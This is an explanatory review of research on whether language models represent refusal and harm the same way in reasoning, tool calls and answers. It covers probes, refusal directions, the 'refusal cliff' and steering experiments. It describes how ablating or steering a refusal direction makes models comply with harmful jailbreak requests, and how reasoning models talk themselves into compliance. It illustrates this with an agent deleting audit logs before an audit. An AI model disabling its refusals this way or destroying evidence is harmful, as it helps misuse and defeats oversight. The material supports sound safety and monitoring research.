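# Whether language models represent refusal, deception and harm the same way when they reason, call tools and answer

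## The parts of an agent's run and how their representations are compared

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In a chat product, all of that text goes to a person. When the model works as an agent, it can write three kinds of text in one run: reasoning, which it writes for its own use before it acts; tool calls, which a surrounding program executes as commands; and answers, which go to a person.

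Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they do most of that training and testing on chat answers, as Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text*. Other researchers have found patterns in models' internal representations that correlate with refusal, harmfulness and deception, and have used them to build monitors and controls, again mostly from chat. If the same patterns appear when a model reasons and calls tools, the monitors should also work on agents. Otherwise, a monitor can do well in testing and still miss a harmful tool call. Few experiments track a concept through a whole run because most groups study reasoning and tool use separately.

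### One short run

Suppose an agent has access to a company's file server, and a user asks it to delete October's access logs before the auditors arrive on Monday. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, describes the order of the text in such a run. The system message comes first and lists the functions the model may call and the arguments each one takes. The user's request follows, and the two together make up the prompt. Special tokens, which represent layout rather than words, mark the start and end of each turn, and the last few in the prompt open the assistant's turn.

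Next, the model writes its reasoning between two special tokens. It might reason that the user wants the logs gone before an audit, which could be destroying evidence, but that the folder is the user's own. It then writes the tool call between two tags, as a structured object with a function name (say, delete_files) and an argument (the October folder). The surrounding program deletes the files and puts the tool result, "412 files deleted", between two different tags. Qwen's template treats this result as a special kind of user message, so it appears where a person's words would. The model then takes another turn and writes the final answer, telling the user that the October logs are gone.

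The run has five segments: prompt, reasoning, tool call, tool result and final answer. The model wrote the reasoning, the call and the answer, and it could have refused in any of them.

Much of the research reads the model's state only at the decision position, the last token the model processes before it begins to write. This run has two decision positions, one at the end of the prompt and one after the tool result. A finding from the first may not hold at the second, where the context also includes the model's own reasoning and tool call.

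### Reading a concept, and changing it

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 5,120 numbers. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the state at the first token of a tool call can already reflect all the reasoning that preceded the call.

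To find a concept in these vectors, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in it, average the hidden states of each set at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

$$r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average for texts with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average for texts without it. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction $r$ of length 1. Projecting a hidden state $x$ onto $r$ (the dot product $x\cdot r$) gives a score for how far $x$ lies along that direction.

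The choice of the two sets matters more than the formula. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, distinguish a harm direction from a refusal direction. Their harm direction is the difference between harmful and benign requests. Their refusal direction is the difference between harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it complied with. Many papers, including the one by Gupta and colleagues, call the harmful-minus-benign difference the "refusal direction".

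A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It learns the weights from labelled examples. The direction above, with a threshold on the score, is about the simplest linear probe. Other training methods pick the weights that best separate the examples, so they also use any other difference between the two sets that helps.

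Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores the threshold for flagging an example, so a probe can rank every example correctly and still flag none of them if all its scores have dropped below the threshold.

Cosine similarity compares two directions: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. Intuition from flat paper misleads a bit here. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is small but is very unlikely to be an accident. (Hidden states don't fill their space evenly, which raises the real chance level somewhat.)

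A probe can find a concept that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states and watch the behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction during generation, $x+c\,r$. Ablation removes the component along the direction, $x-(x\cdot r)\,r$, though the word also covers switching off a neuron or an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens). Patching overwrites part of a hidden state with its value from another run. For example, Gupta and colleagues run the same request with and without tools, then replace the tool run's score along the direction with the score from the run without tools. A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, so a steering result means little without a comparison to equally large changes in random directions.

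### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their method as taking the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, at the special tokens after the instruction. Ablating the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. By the stricter definitions this is a harm direction, measured at the tokens where the refusal forms.

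Gupta and colleagues tested this result on five newer models. Ablation lowered refusal in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. Some of the failures may come from the choice of layer, because the team picked layers by a simpler rule than the original method did, and only Command-R's direction passed that method's check for side effects.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked what the single direction represents. Deleting the special tokens after the instruction makes a model refuse far fewer harmful requests, even though the instruction itself is unchanged. So they compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, focusing on harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states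 of accepted harmful requests were grouped with those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they were grouped with those of accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused were grouped first with other harmless requests and then with refused ones.

Clusters show only correlation, and steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so steering alone doesn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to the instruction, asking whether the request could cause harm, and permitted only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Steering along the harm direction changes that answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction doesn't.

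When a reader of their LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues agreed that their refusal direction may have only a shallow effect, bringing out words that carry a refusal. That weakens the cake example, where the model already answers "No", because a push towards that word would leave the answer unchanged whatever else the direction did. The request about making a bomb is better evidence, because the model starts at "Certainly" and their slides show the refusal direction changing this to "No". If the direction represented harmfulness, it should have strengthened "Certainly" instead.

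The cosine between the harm and refusal directions varies widely across studies. The slides put it at about 0.1 for Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Gupta and colleagues get 0.69 to 0.86 across their five models when they compare a harmful-minus-benign direction with a refused-minus-complied one. These results don't contradict each other, because Zhao and colleagues read harm and refusal at different tokens, whereas Gupta and colleagues read both at the decision position, where the two may already have merged.

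The layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues find that the harm and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. They also extracted both directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's response. At layer 27, each stayed aligned with the corresponding direction from the prompt, so the concepts seem to keep their directions from prompt to answer.

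### Five ways a concept can differ between segments

A probe built on chat may give lower scores in tool calls for any of four reasons. The concept may be absent there, weaker along the same direction, or represented along a different direction, or all the hidden states, harmful and benign alike, may have shifted by a constant offset. The model may also represent the concept exactly as in chat but use it differently, and the probe's scores would not show that difference.

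A two-dimensional example shows how these differ. Suppose that in chat, benign requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (2, 0). The chat direction is then (1, 0), and the chat probe reads only the first coordinate. Suppose also that individual requests are normally distributed around their averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The table gives the results for tool calls in each case.

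| In tool calls the concept is | Benign average | Harmful average | Chat probe's average score, harmful | AUROC of chat probe | AUROC of a probe fitted on tool calls | Cosine with chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same as in chat | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| absent | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| weaker | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| rotated | (0, 0) | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
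| offset | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| used differently | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |

In three of the cases, the chat probe reads 1 for the average harmful request, half of what it reads in chat. In the rotated case, the harmful average is still as far from the benign one as it is in chat (the length of (1, 1.73) is 2), so the lower reading does not mean that the model registers less harm when it calls tools. The harmful average has turned by 60 degrees, and the chat probe measures only part of the difference. Fitting a second probe on tool calls distinguishes a rotated signal from a weaker one, because the new probe recovers all of the lost accuracy if the signal has rotated and none if it is weaker.

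In the offset case, harmful and benign states are as far apart in tool calls as in chat, and the chat probe ranks them just as well, but a threshold chosen for chat is wrong for tool calls. With the threshold at 1, halfway between the chat averages, the probe flags 84% of harmful requests in chat but only half in tool calls. Subtracting each segment's average from its states before comparing segments, as Rodríguez and colleagues do for some of their directions, corrects this.

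No probe will help with the last row. A model might refuse in chat once the score passes 1, but in tool calls only once it passes 3. It would then refuse 84% of harmful requests in chat and 16% in tool calls, even though the hidden states are identical. You can detect this difference in thresholds by comparing behaviour at equal scores, or by intervening. Patching the chat score into the tool call doesn't change the refusal rate on average, because the tool call already had that score. Steering to raise the score by 2 increases refusal in tool calls to 84%.

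Patching also gives different results in the two cases. If the signal is weaker, moving the first coordinate from 1 to 2 restores the average chat state exactly. If it has rotated, the same patch gives (2, 1.73), which has the right chat score but is a state that chat does not typically produce. Because a patch can create such an atypical state, its failure to restore refusal is poor evidence that the concept plays no part.

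In real models, a direction can shrink, turn and shift all at once. Comparing directions at only one layer can also mislead. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares refusal across languages instead of segments, and it reports a cosine of about −0.01 between the Bashkir and English refusal directions at layer 30, which makes them almost perpendicular. But the Bashkir signal peaks later, around layers 35 to 40, so anyone who had looked only at layer 30 could have concluded that the direction was rotated or missing.

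### Why layout gets in the way

Segments differ in more than their role. A tool call, for example, is short, full of brackets and quotation marks, and comes after the reasoning. Hidden states encode these differences too, so a comparison between segments can pick them up instead of differences in how the model represents refusal, deception or harm.

Hidden states strongly encode a step's position in the reasoning. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and took the hidden state just before each step began. A linear probe could tell the state before step 1 from all the others with more than 99% accuracy at every layer. When they dropped the instruction to number the steps, the new hidden states had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the original ones. Yet probes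 trained on the numbered steps still identified steps 1 to 5 with 83 to 93% accuracy at their best layers, against 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The direction that carries a concept can therefore stay the same even when whole hidden states are quite dissimilar, so a low cosine similarity between the average states in reasoning and in tool calls is very weak evidence that the model represents refusal differently in the two.

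The opposite error is to mistake a difference in format for a difference in concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 problems from three datasets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 distinguished the three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

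The paper's title claims more than this result shows. Each dataset represented exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing the dataset also removed the kind of reasoning, and accuracy had to fall to chance whatever the probe was using. The steering test is separate evidence, in which pushing the model from one kind of reasoning towards another did no better than pushing it in 20 random directions (p = 0.286). The study does establish that 100% accuracy can't show whether a probe detects concept or format when the two always vary together. Comparing segments of an agent's run has the same problem, since every tool call in an ordinary run also has the format of a tool call.

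Even the harm direction can have this problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measures it where Zhao and colleagues do, at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token (a full stop or a question mark, for example) explained the scores, and the study stopped using the direction as a comparison for refusal. This doesn't undo Zhao and colleagues' steering result, but it is a reason to check whether the harmful and harmless instructions end with the same tokens before trusting a harm direction from that position.

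One safeguard is to compare a probe with a baseline that doesn't use hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 on the smaller of their two models and 0.77 on the larger. The researchers had decided beforehand that the probe would need a lead of at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and its lead was smaller than that.

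Another method is to keep the text the same and change only the role markers around it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical web text inside different role markers. They found that hidden states encode which segment a text seems to belong to, and that this depends more on the text's style than on the marker around it.

For refusal and harm, the most practical design is to run the same harmful and benign requests through each segment, take the difference between the two kinds within each segment, and then compare those differences across segments. The subtraction removes anything that layout adds equally to both kinds. Centring each segment on its own average has a similar effect, provided that the share of harmful requests is the same in each. In the example above, if half the chat requests are harmful, centring gives scores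 of −1 for benign requests and 1 for harmful ones. If three quarters of the tool-call requests are harmful, the scores become −1.5 and 0.5, so the segments appear to differ even though the hidden states are identical.

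## The refusal signal from the first reasoning token to the last

A chat model commits itself with the first word of its answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and its refusal signal could grow, fade or rotate at any of them. Two studies track the signal throughout the reasoning. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) finds that in poorly aligned models it stays high until the reasoning ends and then drops sharply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) finds it strong at the first token, weak in the middle and strong again at the end. The studies measure different quantities, so their opposite-looking results don't necessarily conflict.

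### A score that collapses as the reasoning closes

Yin and colleagues trained their probe at only one decision position, just before the answer. In a reasoning model, this is the last of a few closing tokens (an end-of-reasoning marker with line breaks around it), which are nearly the same in every run. The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer. Its positive examples are plainly harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset that the model refused. Its negative examples are harmless requests and their answers from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. An answer counted as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in its first 32 tokens. After training on 256 examples, the probe classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly.

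They then ran the same probe on every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They called its output, a probability between 0 and 1, the refusal score. When poorly aligned models receive harmful requests, the score climbs to a plateau and then falls sharply at the closing tokens. This fall is the "refusal cliff" of the title, and it is larger in the deeper layers.

The study covers ten open-weight reasoning models and focuses on two, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1. Both show the cliff. Qwen3-Thinking and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning do well on safety benchmarks, and their scores drop little or not at all, and may rise, as they finish reasoning. During the plateau, the poorly aligned models score about as high as their well-aligned relatives. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned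 models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse them, but something suppresses that intention at the last moment.

Some of the contrast between models follows from how the probe works. It is designed to predict refusal at the closing tokens, so a model that refuses harmful requests should end with a high score and a model that answers them with a low one. The plateau is more surprising, because the score is high there even in models that go on to comply.

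### The heads behind the drop, and the repair

The closing tokens barely vary, so any information there that distinguishes a harmful request must come from earlier text through the attention heads. Yin and colleagues isolated each head's contribution to the hidden state at the cliff by setting all the other heads in its layer to zero, then ran the probe on that contribution alone. Most heads barely changed the probe's score. A few, scattered across the deeper layers, lowered it a lot, and the team named them refusal suppression heads.

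Next they switched these heads off, using cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10%. At the 3% cut-off, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of the requests in two benchmarks, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. Without intervention, the two R1-distilled models had answered between 19% and 38% of the requests harmfully. At the 10% cut-off, the refusal score more than doubled, but they didn't generate answers at that setting because removing so many heads can damage the model's writing.

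The heads were selected because they lower the score, so its rise is close to automatic. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence because it is measured without the probe. But a model that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also give few harmful answers, and Yin and colleagues report no test of whether the altered models still help with benign requests. The heads therefore affect the outcome, but it is unclear whether they carry a decision specific to harmful requests or something broader, such as a general readiness to answer.

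The repair uses the cliff to choose training data. For each of the roughly 40,000 examples in WildJailbreak's training set, the team subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau, then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest drops. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8B model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7B model. Training on the full set reduced them further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by about two points, compared with about one point for the 700. The selected share is given as 1.7% in the paper's abstract and 1.3% in its introduction. The abstract is right, because 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75%.

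It is less clear whether the cliff is what makes these 700 examples effective. The rival selections contained 5,616 and 21,566 examples, and none was a random sample of 700. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) got a low rate of harmful answers from another small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, by mixing 50 randomly drawn safety examples into its training data. Those 50 came from a curated set of 1,000, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that small amounts of safety data have a large effect on such models however the examples are chosen.

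### A gap that is wide at both ends

Ri and colleagues measured how much runs that end in refusal differ from runs that end in compliance, separately at each position in the reasoning, instead of using one probe throughout. Their four main models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think from the Allen Institute for AI, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 6,750 benign prompts chosen because they look harmful. Four safety classifiers judged each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three of them labeled it one.

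Within each set of prompts, they compared the two groups at 100 evenly spaced positions in the reasoning, again in the last layer. The measure is a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert\mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average hidden states at position $t$ for runs that end in refusal and in compliance. $\Sigma_W(t)$ is the sum of the two groups' covariance matrices, and its trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. J is the squared distance between the group averages, relative to how widely individual runs scatter around them. Before computing J, Ri and colleagues rescale each coordinate at each position to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

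In all four models, J starts high, falls through the middle of the reasoning and rises again at the end. Five other models show the same pattern, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a cliff.

The team trained a logistic regression on the first token's hidden state to predict the final outcome. On held-out prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts. A similar classifier that saw only the first token's text stayed near chance, at 0.50 to 0.60 when the team pooled harmful and benign prompts, so the opening word alone barely predicts the outcome.

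The classifier in that control sees only the first word of the reasoning, which tends to be a stock word such as "Okay" and so carries almost no information. The hidden state at that word already reflects the entire prompt. A fairer comparison would be a classifier that reads the prompt's text, because some kinds of prompt draw more refusals than others. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refuses 58%, 43% and 3% of the requests in the three main benign benchmarks. Knowing only which benchmark a request came from would give an AUROC of about 0.67 on those three. The first-token probe clearly does better than that, but its lead over a classifier that reads the prompt well is probably smaller than its lead over chance.

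Ri and colleagues also trained new probes at 20 positions in the prompt. The probes predicted poorly through most of the prompt and much better near the end. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found, that states separate by refusal only at the end of the prompt. In reasoning models, some of the refusal signal is therefore in place before the reasoning begins.

### How early the outcome settles

For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final answers. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that refuse, then $4q(1-q)$ measures how much the answers disagree. It is 0 when all eight agree, and averages 0.875 when each answer has a 50% chance of refusing. At the 20% cut, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further at later cuts.

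An average doesn't show how the disagreement is distributed across prompts. A value of 0.2 could mean that every prompt has about 6 dissenting answers in 100, or that the outcome is certain for nearly four fifths of the prompts and evenly split for the rest. Because the model answers straight from the cut, the test shows that a short prefix nearly fixes what the model would say if it had to answer at once. It doesn't show whether the missing 80% of the reasoning would have changed that answer.

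Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, come closer to that, because they let the model write the rest of its reasoning after each cut. They picked 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended on the reasoning. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome usually settled within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, which Ri and colleagues also tested, it settled gradually throughout the reasoning. So "settled by 20%" is a fair summary for the average prompt, but not for prompts like these in at least one of the four models.

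Much of the reasoning nevertheless reads as if the model were still deciding whether to refuse. Ri and colleagues had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and looked for swings between refusal and compliance. Between 15% and 34% of runs contained at least one. They then sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. In 72.8% to 76.6% of cases, depending on the model, the swing came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Those that did nearly always moved the answer in the direction the words suggested, so the apparent deliberation is sometimes real.

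### How one set of hidden states gives both curves

Yin and colleagues plot how far harmful requests lie along one direction. Ri and colleagues plot how far refused requests lie from answered ones, a distance that can grow even while the value Yin and colleagues plot falls.

A two-dimensional example shows this. The first coordinate represents how harmful the request seems, and the second represents whether the model is about to open with a refusal. Benign requests average (0, 0) throughout. The fixed probe is trained at the last token on refused harmful requests averaging (2, 2) and answered benign ones averaging (0, 0). It therefore adds the coordinates and predicts a refusal when the sum is above 2. Individual requests scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates, and J compares only harmful requests, without the rescaling.

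| Position in the reasoning | Harmful, later refused | Harmful, later answered | Fixed probe's score for harmful, later answered | J, refused against answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (3, 0.5) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.06 |
| Last token | (2, 2) | (2, −1) | 1 | 2.25 |

The probe's score for harmful requests that the model answers falls from 3 to 1, forming a cliff. Over the same stretch, J rises from 0.06 to 2.25, forming the right-hand side of a valley. Midway through the reasoning, the probe's score is high because the requests look harmful, and J is low because refused and answered requests look about equally harmful.

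A fixed probe gives wrong readings if the signal has rotated or shifted by an offset. A fresh measure such as J avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the signal stays the same. J would be just as high at the first and last tokens if the direction had turned by 90 degrees in between. The valley in J therefore doesn't show that the model has one refusal representation that fades and returns.

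J is also a cruder measure than a probe trained separately at each position would be, because it divides by the total scatter across all coordinates, including the thousands that have nothing to do with refusal. If the two groups differed by three standard deviations along only one of 5,120 coordinates, J would be about 0.0009, but a probe that reads that coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.98. Reasoning text varies least at its first and last tokens and most in between, so this variation could produce part of the dip in J without any loss of refusal information. The measurements in the prompt weakly support this, since the rise towards its end is steepest in J and gentler in the AUROC of the fitted probes.

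Differences between models can't explain the contrast between the studies, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B has both the cliff and the valley, and Phi-4-Reasoning has the valley with little or no cliff. The studies do use different labels. Yin and colleagues trained their probe to separate refused harmful requests from answered benign ones, so it could use harmfulness, refusal or both. Ri and colleagues removed most of this overlap between harmfulness and refusal by comparing refusal with compliance within each set of prompts.

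### Whether the fixed score measures an intention

Yin and colleagues describe the plateau as an intention to refuse, but their probe's accuracy of more than 95% applies to the last token. The probe may not measure the same thing a thousand tokens earlier. Probes can be fragile even under smaller changes. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes with fixed weights correctly classified 20.6% to 28.9% of new numbered texts, but only 11.1% to 12.2% when the same sentences had no numbering. Neither a low score nor a high one in a new setting shows whether the information is still there.

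The most obvious alternative explanation for the plateau is that the signal tracks harmfulness rather than refusal. Every positive example in the training set was harmful and every negative one harmless, so a pure harm detector would have passed the validation test. A model can also detect harm without being about to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a small test on unsafe medical requests, using the model's verbalized thoughts as it read and wrote. A safety concern appeared during reading in 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse, and in none of 20 benign ones. Refusal language appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but during writing in all of them. In the six cases where the model complied, the same concerns appeared, but a refusal stance never did. Yong and Bach likewise found that reasoning models that answer harmful requests still classify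 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked.

The interpretation that the probe detects harm fits less well at the last token. The requests there are as harmful as before, yet the score drops when the model is about to comply, so the probe must also be detecting something tied to the answer. This may be the answer's first words, since the last layer is used to predict the next token, and at the end of the reasoning that token begins either an apology or an answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that when Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it can't answer, a probe on its last layer mainly detects the vocabulary that opens a refusal. Safety refusals may work differently. If they work the same way, the probe's score at the last token reflects the upcoming phrase. In the middle of a sentence of reasoning, no such phrase is coming, so the score must depend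 on something else.

Part of the drop could be an offset that the closing tokens apply to all requests. Yin and colleagues note that harmful requests show a cliff and benign ones don't, although both end in the same closing tokens. This doesn't rule out a common offset, because the refusal score is a probability, and a probability near 0 has little room to fall. Suppose harmful requests score 0.90 on the plateau and benign ones 0.05, and the closing tokens subtract 3 from the probe's sum for both before the probe converts it into a probability. The harmful score drops to 0.31 and the benign one to 0.003, so only the harmful requests would show a cliff on a graph. Plotting the sum before the conversion would show whether the benign requests drop too.

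Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, used different fixed directions and found the collapse at a different point, the first generated token. They took their refusal directions from ordinary chat models built on the same base models as the R1-distilled ones. They switched off attention heads important for refusal, recorded how the hidden states changed, and averaged the resulting scores over all layers. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which Yin and colleagues also studied, the score partly follows the chat model's through the prompt, then drops at the first generated token. The drop is large in the 8B and 14B models and modest in the 7B model. In the 8B model it also occurs on harmless prompts, so some of it probably comes from starting to reason rather than from the harmful request.

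This early drop is linked to behaviour. When Yang and colleagues added their direction back at the first generated token alone, harmful answers fell from 49% to 15% in the 7B model and from 37% to 7% in the 8B model. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" reduced them to 20% and 4%. Yet when Yin and colleagues used a probe to measure the refusal signal in such models, it persisted until the reasoning ended. If both scores simply measured the model's intention to refuse, they should agree on when it disappears.

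The best evidence for the intention reading comes from a test in which Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. It refused more often, and the cliff was smaller. This is what one would expect if an intention to refuse existed during the plateau. But the same result counts against the score as a measure of that intention. If the plateau is flat while later cuts produce fewer refusals, then something that matters to the outcome changes during the reasoning, and the score misses it. Ri and colleagues saw a similar trend in three of their four models, where more reasoning generally meant more compliance. (GPT-OSS-20B went the other way.)

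Yong and Bach measured such changes with two directions, one for perceived harmfulness and one for compliance. They traced both through the reasoning of s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems, in 102 cases where the model reasoned its way into complying with a harmful request (for instance by assuming that the user "is just curious"). A sentence justifying compliance raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained such a justification, both scores barely changed. In this model, the shift happens sentence by sentence, well before the closing tokens.

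These directions are also fixed and come from the parent chat model, so they could have had the same problem as the refusal score. But Yong and Bach tested one of them where they used it. They steered the model towards perceiving more harm right after an excusing sentence, and the more strongly they steered, the more often it refused. The plateau could be tested in a similar way. We would have good reason to call the plateau an intention if lowering the refusal score in mid-reasoning made models comply more often than equally large random changes did, or if harmful requests with higher plateaus ended in refusal more often. Until then, it is safer to assume that the plateau mostly reflects recognition of harm, and that the score predicts refusal only near the tokens on which the probe was trained.

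## How the written reasoning carries a refusal into the answer

A refusal can reach the answer by two routes. As the model writes its answer, its attention heads draw on the hidden states of the prompt, which already contain some of the refusal signal. They also draw on the reasoning text, which the model wrote under the influence of those states. In the example of the October logs, the model might refuse because of the refusal signal in its hidden states at the end of the prompt, or because its context now includes the words "this could be destroying evidence". In an ordinary run, both usually lead to the same answer, so watching the run doesn't show which one the answer depends on. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

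### Steering with the reasoning kept, removed or rewritten

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried this on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a refusal cliff. (The first author is not the Yang of *First Token Matters*.) They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused in their setup. They then steered the model towards compliance, using a direction computed as the difference between refused harmful requests and harmless ones, which therefore mixes harm with refusal. They added the direction at every token and varied what happened to the reasoning.

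| Hidden states | Reasoning | Requests the model complied with, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| not steered | original | 0 |
| steered | original | 39 |
| steered | removed | 70 |
| steered | rewritten under steering | 94 |
| not steered | rewritten under steering | 48 |

When the original reasoning is left in place, steering changes the hidden states but not the words, and the model still refuses 61 of the 100 requests it had refused before. Using a direction taken from the end of the reasoning raises compliance only slightly, from 39 requests to 43. With the first direction, removing the reasoning raises compliance from 39 to 70, and Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that the text had been counteracting the steering. That is plausible, but they didn't test removing the reasoning without steering. If the model complies with many of these requests simply because it has no reasoning to read,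 the 70 compliances are weaker evidence that the text counteracts steering. They also didn't compare their results with steering along random directions of equal size.

The last row best isolates the effect of the written reasoning. The model reads reasoning it wrote under steering, but the steering is now off, so any difference from the baseline must have come through the words. The hidden states also differ, but only because the model computes them from different words. According to the paper's abstract, the text retains 48% of the effect, but 48% is the share of all requests. The share of the effect is 48 out of 94, or 51%.

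The two routes also seem to reinforce each other. Steering with the old text gives 39 compliances, the new text without steering gives 48, and the two changes together give 94. Even if no request appears in both of the first two groups, they account for only 87 of the 94, so at least 7 requests needed both changes. If the groups overlap as much as chance would predict, about 26 requests needed both.

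These rates are rough. The 39 and 43 are the best results across all the layers tried, and the classifier that judged refusals agreed with human labels on 43 of 50 responses. The baseline of zero is also odd, because on the same benchmark and model, Yin and colleagues found that 32% of answers were harmful before their repair, and *First Token Matters* reports 45%. JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests, so Yang, Meier and colleagues can't have reached zero by selecting the ones the model refuses. Differences in sampling, prompt format and scoring are a more likely explanation, so comparisons within the study are more reliable than the absolute rates.

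In one of the paper's printed examples, steering succeeded with the original reasoning, but that reasoning works through the harmful task and never concludes that the model should refuse. The model still refused without steering, so the written reasoning did not carry the refusal in that case. The same may be true of some of the other 38 successes.

These results come from one small distilled model, which learned to reason by imitating text and may therefore depend on its written reasoning more than other models do. The experiment shows that written reasoning can carry part of a refusal into the answer, but one model isn't enough to show how large that part usually is.

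### Five lines of reasoning for one prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied the same question in four models without using the hidden states. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five reasoning traces, then five answers from each trace. Because the prompt stays the same, consistent differences between the traces' answers must come from the text of the traces. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance), then compared the standard deviation across all 25 of a prompt's answers with the average standard deviation among the five answers from a single trace.

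| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one reasoning trace | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
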